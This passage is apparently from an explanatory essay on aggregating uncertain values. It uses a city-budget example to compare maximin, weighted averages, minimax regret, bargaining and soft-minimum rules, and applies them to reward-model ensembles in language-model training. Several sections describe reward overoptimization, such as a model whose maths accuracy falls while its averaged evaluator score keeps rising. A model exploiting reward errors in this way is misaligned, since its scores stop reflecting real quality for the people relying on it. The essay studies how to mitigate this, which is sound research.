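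These figures also depend on a separate reward model used as a stand-in for true quality. Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise in a judge like this looks exactly like an error shared by all the scorers, so a poor judge makes the ensemble look worse than it is. Choosing a good judge isn't easy. They compared two candidates from different families, whose scores had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions.

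A second test avoided this problem by using school maths questions with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each question, and five reward models scored them. By the reported averages, 44 of the 120 test questions had at least one correct answer among the 32.

| Rule for choosing an answer | Correct answers chosen, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single scorer | 9 |
| Mean | 12 |
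| Lowest score | 13 |

Choosing the answer with the highest lowest score got one more question right than choosing the answer with the highest mean score, a difference well within the range of chance. After the researchers adjusted for each question's average error, the chosen answer's score overstated its quality more under the lowest-score rule than under the mean. Every rule failed to pick a correct answer for more than two thirds of the questions that had one. The language model answered only about 3 per cent of the questions correctly on a typical attempt, so these results are weak evidence about more capable systems.

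*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the mean of four evaluators' scores rather than the lowest. The evaluators were Qwen3-4B itself and three fixed models from other developers. Accuracy on school maths questions improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the mean score kept rising. Training on the lowest score might have delayed this if at least one evaluator's score had dropped as accuracy fell, but the experiment didn't test that.

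### When more scorers help

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) show under what conditions adding reward models would lead to the intended behaviour when their scores are averaged. They treat each reward model as an independent draw from a distribution of possible training runs. They assume that the rewards are bounded and that the language model achieves the highest possible value of the mean reward minus a KL penalty.

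As the number of reward models n grows, their mean approaches the average reward over all possible training runs. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the language model's true reward then approaches that of a model trained on this average, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The language model ends up as good as one trained on the intended reward itself if the average equals the intended reward, which means the reward models are unbiased (their errors cancel out on average).

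Shared training breaks this condition. If people slightly preferred longer summaries in the original data, and reward models exaggerate that preference regardless of random seed, the average over all possible runs also exaggerates it. Adding runs therefore brings the ensemble closer to the wrong reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest this explains the failures Eisenstein and colleagues observed, but they ran no ensemble experiments of their own.

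Even with unbiased reward models, the gap could start out very large. The proof multiplies the error in the reward by a constant that grows as the KL penalty weakens. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the constant could be as large as 7.4 when the penalty has a weight of 1, and nearly 5 billion when it has a weight of 0.1. These are worst cases, but developers who optimize hard may still find little reassurance in the 1/√n rate.

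The result doesn't hold for the lowest score. Even if the reward models are unbiased, a large ensemble can reject the better of two responses because that response's scores are noisier, as the large value set did with the clinic and the library. Adding more reward models makes this mistake more likely.

### Value sets that people write down

Members of a trained ensemble usually estimate the same thing, whereas A and B represent different views of what the city should fund. So the mean's good results in these experiments don't show that the city should average A and B.

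The experiments also didn't measure the main benefit of a value set, which is protecting several legitimate views. Each test judged the final responses by a single standard, such as a larger reward model or a known answer. Measuring that protection would require scoring the responses under each view, especially the one that rates them lowest.

Written rubrics are a closer match, because people or AI systems can state each criterion deliberately. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the usual method, which checks each criterion separately and adds up the weights of those the response meets. A response can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. Suppose a rubric for medical advice gives 3 points for a warning about a dangerous symptom and 1 point for each of four style criteria. A response that meets all four style criteria but omits the warning gets 4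 of the 7 points, one more than a response that gives the warning but meets none of the style criteria.

One alternative is to group criteria and give credit only if a response meets all of them. When each criterion scores 0 or 1, this is the same as taking the lowest score in the group. If all five criteria formed one group, the response without the warning and the one with the warning but poor style would both score 0. The rule would prevent the trade, but the language model couldn't learn from these scores which response was better.

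Afrin and Shihab's proof also applies to written sets, since it doesn't depend on where the scores come from. If every member overrates long answers, no way of combining their scores will reveal the error. People who write a set can add a member that penalizes length, but only after they notice the problem, whereas training another reward model on the same data would probably repeat the error. Eisenstein and colleagues identified the lists and the overlong summaries by hand, since the reward models' scores didn't reveal them.

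## Which decision rules depend less on the edges?

When Eisenstein and colleagues compared ways of combining reward models' scores, the mean usually beat the lowest score. An average seems a natural alternative to maximin because it draws on every member of a set, while maximin depends only on the edge. Unlike maximin, an average requires a credence for each member, which is the planner's probability that the member is the right one.

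Suppose the council gives A and B a credence of 0.45 each and C a credence of 0.1. The table shows how many of the ten units schools get under five rules, and how that amount changes when the inputs change. Health gets the rest.

| Rule | As stated | C doubled | 5 added to C | C's credence cut to 0.01 | 0.04 of credence moved from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 7.69 | 5.56 | 5 | 7.69 | 7.69 |
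| Weighted average | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 5 | 5.56 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Weighted sum of logarithms | 6.02 | 6.02 | 5.40 | 5.11 | 5.47 |
| Soft minimum, sharpness 1 | 6.28 | 5.33 | 5.02 | 5.23 | 6.21 |

Parks get nothing in any row. Moving money from parks to schools never lowers a score under A, B or C, so no sensible way of combining the three can make up for the missing member D.

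### The weighted average

The average of the three members, weighted by credence, is (0.54, 0.59, 0). Schools have the largest weight in this average, so they get all ten units. An average of linear functions is linear, so the choice is again a corner of the feasible set.

Very small differences can determine which corner is chosen. If the council raised its credence in A from 0.45 to 0.49 and lowered its credence in B to 0.41, the average would become (0.572, 0.558, 0) and all ten units would go to health. Multiplying A's weights by 1.2 would also send all ten units to health. Probably no one could justify their credences or scales that precisely.

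### Armstrong's case for averaging

The AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong nevertheless defends averages in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. His planner has a list of features that might matter but doesn't know which ones do. Some may be necessary, meaning that everything else loses its value if they fall below zero. Suppose only one candidate in a trillion trillion is necessary. A planner who averages treats losing one candidate as a tiny expected loss, while a planner who uses a hard minimum treats it as the loss of everything. If one candidate has already fallen below zero, the planner who uses a hard minimum would give up nearly all other value for a tiny chance of restoring it.

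The city can make a similar trade. Suppose the set contains A and E = (0, 0, 0.01), which puts a very small weight on parks and none on anything else. The budget (10, 0, 0) scores 10 under A and 0 under E. The maximin choice is about (0.1, 0, 9.9), which scores 0.099 under both, so the city gives up 9.9 points under A to gain about a tenth of a point under E. If A's weight on health were a million instead of 1, the city would give up almost ten million points for the same gain. Rescaling E would make the trade less lopsided, but a minimum doesn't show how much of one member's score is worth giving up for another's.

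Armstrong also claims that any good reason for caution can be included in the average. In the playground example, moving the last unit out of parks gains 0.6 but loses 5 if playgrounds then become dangerous. A planner who gives the danger a credence above 12 per cent expects to lose more than the 0.6 gained, and so leaves the unit in parks without using a minimum. Armstrong calls this part of the argument "not fully proven", and accepts that Goodhart's law remains a problem for any rule if the planner has missed an important feature.

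The minimax theorem gives the claim some support because, whenever the feasible set is convex, the maximin choice is a best reply to some weighted average of the members. For the city, though, that average is 38 per cent A and 62 per cent C, and nobody on the council holds those credences.

A reader's comment on Armstrong's post describes a case where planning for the worst makes sense. An opponent has a limited number of landmines and hides them where a vehicle is most likely to hit one. A driver who can't predict the opponent should assume the worst placement, because the opponent was looking for it. Although nobody chooses a city's values to hurt it, a powerful search can have a similar effect, because it finds the options that the members overrate most.

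### Are credences any better grounded than edges?

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, replies to Armstrong in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that averaging several slightly wrong functions produces another slightly wrong function. The average may withstand more optimization than the functions it combines, but Demski sees no reason why it should withstand an unlimited amount.

Hedging also protects a member less than the word suggests, because a credence sets the rate at which the planner trades one member's score against another's and doesn't reserve a share of the resources. In the city example, A has a credence of 0.45, yet the budget with the highest average scores 2 under A, the lowest score possible when all ten units go to health and schools. Demski's first estimate was that a member needs a credence above one half to be sure of affecting the choice, because otherwise the others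 can outweigh it.

Armstrong answers that this is true only if value is roughly proportional to resources. If value collapses when something important runs out, the average will protect that thing, as it protected the playgrounds. This is a fair answer, but it depends on someone having included the collapse in the set and given it enough credence.

*AISC team report*, from the research programme AI Safety Camp, says that averaging avoids Goodhart's law, but only if the planner has correct beliefs about how good the approximation is. The planner can learn some of these beliefs from experience. If options with estimated values above 0.99 have turned out to be worth 0.5 on average, it can mark such estimates down. Demski thinks this correction helps a lot with regressional Goodhart but leaves extremal Goodhart in place, because the planner has rarely seen extreme options. The problem is worse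 for values, since the planner may never observe a true score.

Averaging over the set also requires the set to contain the person's true values. Armstrong ensures this by defining those values as the output of a specified procedure. Demski would prefer a method that doesn't assume the set contains them, partly because people may not have an exact utility function to find.

### Minimax regret

An option's regret under a member of the set is the gap between its score and the best score available under that member. Under the rule described in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012), a planner who knows only that the utility function lies in some set chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

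| Option | Regret under A | Regret under B | Regret under C | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5, 0) | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| (2.31, 7.69, 0) | 6.15 | 1.85 | 1.15 | 6.15 |
| (0, 10, 0) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Under minimax regret, C no longer binds, because the best score under C is only 5 and a poor choice therefore loses less. Adding a constant to every score under C leaves the regrets unchanged, since the best score and the actual score rise together. But doubling the scores under C doubles its regrets. The best score is then 10 under all three members, so every regret is 10 minus a score, and minimax regret picks the same budget as maximin.

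The edge of the set still determines the choice. Regret under u is the largest value of u·y − u·x over all feasible options y. Each of these expressions is linear in u, so their maximum is convex in u. By Bauer's principle, regret is therefore largest at an extreme point, and the planner can again delete every mixture without changing the result.

Minimax regret is also sensitive to options the planner rejects. Suppose a foundation offers schools 14 units if the city spends nothing on health or parks. The offer's largest regret is 7.2, under A. The best of the old budgets has a largest regret of 6, so the city declines. But because the offer raises the best score under B from 10 to 14, the choice among the old budgets moves from (5, 5, 0) to (2.5, 7.5, 0). A planner who uses this rule must get both the scales and the list of feasible options right.

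### The weighted sum of logarithms

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat moral theories as parties to a negotiation and apply a solution that John Nash proposed for bargaining between people. If pᵢ is the credence in member i and dᵢ is the score it gives if negotiations fail, the planner maximizes

Σ pᵢ ln(uᵢ·x − dᵢ).

Doubling a member's scores along with dᵢ only adds a constant to this sum, so the choice doesn't depend on scale. The logarithm falls without limit as a member's gain approaches zero, so the planner never gives up all of one member's gain to benefit the others, however low that member's credence. But a low-credence member has only a modest effect. Cutting C's credence from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the amount for schools from 6.02 to 5.11, whereas maximin would keep it at 7.69. As long as every credence is positive, the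 planner never picks a dominated option, which maximin sometimes permits.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's leading example resembles the city's problem. James wants to divide a charitable budget between poverty and animal welfare but is very unsure how to weigh them against each other. Many people in this position want to split the money, but averaging would put it all into one cause unless the returns diminish. In the city, suppose the council considers only A and B, with credences of 0.7 and 0.3, and sets each member's zero at its lowest score among the budgets that divide all ten units between health and schools. The rule then gives (7, 3, 0), which matches the credences.

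If zero were set at no spending instead, the choice would be (8, 2, 0). The rule's main weakness is that its choice depends on where zero is set. With A, B and C, moving zero from no spending to last year's budget of (4, 4, 2) changes the amount for schools from 6.02 to 5.20. If last year's budget had been (6, 4, 0), which no other budget beats under both A and B, the rule would give no answer. Negotiators usually know what will happen if talks fail, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that negotiation between moral theories is only a metaphor, so no fact settles where zero should be.

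They also point out that the rule uses expected scores, so it ranks the budget (7, 3, 0) equal to a lottery that gives everything to health with probability 0.7 and everything to schools otherwise. They doubt that people who want to split a budget would be equally happy with the lottery.

The result also depends on how the planner groups decisions. Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She splits her credence equally between two theories, one that treats the donation as much more important and one that treats the killing as much more important. If she applies the bargaining rule to each decision separately, she tosses a coin both times, and her expected score is 0 under each theory. If she applies it to both decisions together, she lets the two die and donates to reducing extinction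 risk, which scores 9 under each theory. A city whose departments set their budgets separately could lose value in the same way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of averaging.

### The soft minimum

A planner can also choose a point between the average and the minimum. Let an opponent choose shares qᵢ for the members, adding up to one, and pay a charge for moving away from the credences pᵢ:

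S(x) = min over q of ( Σ qᵢ(uᵢ·x) + (1/k) Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ).

The second sum is the KL divergence between the shares and the credences, and k is the sharpness. At the minimum, the opponent can't gain by moving a little share from one member to another, so uᵢ·x + (1/k) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) must be the same for every member. The shares are therefore proportional to pᵢ exp(−k uᵢ·x). Dividing by their total to make them add up to one, and putting them back into the formula, gives

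S(x) = −(1/k) ln( Σ pᵢ exp(−k uᵢ·x) ).

When k is close to zero, any movement carries a very large penalty, so S is close to the average. With k = 1, the city chooses about (3.7, 6.3, 0), and the opponent raises C's share from 10 per cent, its credence, to 55 per cent.

The effect of the credences on S(x) shrinks toward zero as k grows. The opponent can always put all the weight on the lowest-scoring member, which incurs a penalty of (1/k) ln(1/p), where p is that member's credence. S(x) therefore lies between W(x) and W(x) plus this penalty. For C the penalty is 2.3/k, or 0.023 when k = 100.

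| Sharpness | Schools, if C's credence is 0.1 | Schools, if C's credence is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.28 | 5.23 |
| 10 | 7.54 | 7.36 |
| 100 | 7.68 | 7.66 |
| No limit (maximin) | 7.69 | 7.69 |

But if the planner gives a member a credence of exactly zero, the penalty is infinite at any sharpness, which has the same effect as leaving that member out of the set.

Hahami and colleagues derive this formula for reward models. They prefer the mean minus a multiple of the variance when there are only a few reward models, but warn that this shortcut can give a value below every model's score. At k = 10, the shortcut gives the budget (5, 5, 0) a value of 0.14, although its lowest score is 2.5 and the exact soft minimum is 2.73.

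The soft minimum reduces the influence of the edge, but it is exposed to more kinds of error than the other rules because its choice depends on the scale, the zero point, the credences and the sharpness. Multiplying every member by two, which doesn't change the choice under maximin, has the same effect on the soft minimum's choice as doubling the sharpness.

If the planner also doubts the forecasts behind the scores, they may need to set a second KL penalty. In *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, Hashidate (2026) studies someone who distrusts several models of the world and is also unsure which of them holds. The two KL penalties reduce to one exactly when both kinds of doubt have the same penalty weight.

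### Charging for a bad fit

A utility function is either inside a value set or outside it, so somebody has to decide where the edge goes. A planner can instead consider every candidate and penalize the opponent more for using less plausible ones. Economists have a general theory of such penalties for beliefs about the world, called "variational preferences", which *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) reviews. Maximin is the special case where the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside.

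*Sail into the Headwind* applies the idea to language models. Apart from a term that encourages varied responses, its rule is

max over π ( min over r of ( L(r) + η(E_π[r] − E_π′[r]) ) ).

Here π is the language model's policy and r is a candidate reward function. The misfit L(r) is larger when people's recorded choices would be less probable if r were correct. The rule subtracts the average reward of a baseline policy π′ because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. With a larger η, misfit counts less against the opponent's choice of r.

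Suppose one response has beaten a standard response in 75 of 100 comparisons, and a new response has won its only comparison. Relative to the standard response, the best-fitting reward for the well-tested response is ln 3, or about 1.10. The new response has no best-fitting reward, because a higher reward always makes its single win more probable. A system that maximized the fitted reward would choose the new response.

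Under the charge, the opponent lowers a response's reward until a further cut would raise the charge by more than it lowers the reward. For a response with w wins in n comparisons, it stops where the reward implies a win rate of (w − η)/n. With η = 0.8, that rate is 74.2 per cent for the well-tested response and 20 per cent for the new one. Dividing the extra misfit by η and adding it to the reward gives worst cases of 1.08 and 0.63, so the system chooses the well-tested response.

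But with η = 0.5, the worst cases are 1.09 and 1.39, and the system chooses the new one. The charge removes the sharp edge, but someone still has to choose the size of the charge. For beliefs about the world, *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) describes how the two methods are linked. The size of the charge acts as a Lagrange multiplier on a set with a hard limit.

### Results with penalized rewards

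*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier version of the method. It shows that, under certain conditions, the opponent's charge becomes a simple training rule, in which the model learns from the comparisons and also imitates good responses. In the paper's small example, the only data are one comparison in which response a beat response b. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, can satisfy this comparison while giving half the probability to a third response that is the worst of the three and that nobody evaluated. The imitation term moves all the probability to a.

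*Sail into the Headwind* tested several methods on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4-Turbo. "Base" models had less prior training in following instructions than "instruct" models. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Method | Small dataset, base | Small dataset, instruct | Large dataset, base | Large dataset, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 2.4 | 23.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 |
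| DPO | 10.0 | 29.6 | 13.3 | 38.4 |
| DPO with imitation | 7.9 | 27.0 | 9.5 | 39.0 |
| Charge for misfit | 19.0 | 31.5 | 16.0 | 38.0 |
| Charge for misfit, with adjusted labels | 21.5 | 34.8 | 17.3 | 41.5 |

The method with the penalty did better than DPO in three settings and slightly worse in the fourth. It's hard to attribute the gains to the penalty alone, because the method also corrects for response length. DPO with imitation, which comes from a similar worst-case argument, did worse than plain DPO in three of the four settings, though Liu, Lu and colleagues had found it better in their own tests.

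The penalty protects against choosing poor options that look good by chance, but good options that look bad by chance can still be lost. *Sail into the Headwind* proves that if the data contain few comparisons involving a good response, the rule can move the model away from that response even when the original model already gave it a high probability. The adjusted labels in the last row address this by keeping the model close to the original where data are sparse. The main guarantee also assumes that the true reward is among the candidates.

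Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, made the reward model itself cautious by training it to give low scores to the responses that a best-of-64 search would select, while still fitting the human comparisons. They then optimized a language model with 1 billion parameters and measured how often another model preferred its summaries to human ones.

| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
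|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Cautious | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to very poor summaries, while the cautious one did not. But the best result with the cautious model was only 0.6 percentage points above the usual combination of an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. The gain was larger, from 91.8 to 98.3, for completing film reviews, where the true reward was known.

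*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) still uses the strict minimum, taking the lowest reward over an ensemble after centring each member's rewards.

### Asking before acting

If the planner can ask a question before choosing, the binding members help identify a useful one. Ruling out B wouldn't change the city's maximin budget, but ruling out C would raise the guarantee from 3.85 to 6. The planner should therefore ask a question to which A and C imply different answers, such as whether residents prefer (5, 5, 0) or (2.31, 7.69, 0). If residents choose the even split, only A remains, and the city can guarantee 10. If they choose the other budget, B and C remain, and giving everything to schools guarantees 5.

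Researchers who study preference elicitation have developed this idea mostly with regret. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes the "current solution" strategy. The system finds the option with the smallest maximum regret and the "witness", the option an opponent would name as the better choice. It then asks only about the parts of the utility function that determine the regret between the two. The strategy reduced regret with few questions in earlier tests across several domains.

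For the city, the current solution is (5, 5, 0) and one witness is (10, 0, 0). The planner could ask residents to choose between them. If they choose the witness, only A fits their answer, and the city should fund health. If they choose the even split, B and C remain, and (0, 10, 0) is the best budget under both. Either answer cuts the maximum regret from 4 to 0. *RIGA* (2023) describes the usual procedure of asking questions until maximum regret falls below a chosen tolerance. When maximum regret is zero, the choice is the best one for the person even if several members of the set remain.

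However, a single wrong answer can rule out the true function. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) avoids this by using each answer to update credences, and it chooses questions by expected regret. The planner then depends less on any one answer but has to supply starting credences.

For AI systems, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes a similar loop. Developers train a reward model on all the human data they have, train a policy to maximize it, collect new human preferences about what that policy does, and repeat. The new data cover the behavior where the policy is most likely to be exploiting an error in the reward model.

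In the discussion under Demski's post, a reader suggests that a system should ask for clarification whenever plausible utility functions disagree strongly about a plan. Demski replies that at some point more questions are no longer worth asking, and the system then optimizes hard against whatever uncertainty remains. And if A and B represent residents who really disagree, no answer will remove either of them from the set.

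Questions aimed at binding members also don't test whether the set includes the residents' true weights. Under all three members, (5, 5, 0) scores higher than last year's (4, 4, 2), so a planner trying to choose between A, B and C has no reason to ask residents to compare those budgets. Residents whose true weights are D would prefer last year's budget, and their answer would show that the set is missing something. To find such gaps, the planner has to ask residents about some comparisons that come out the same under every member.
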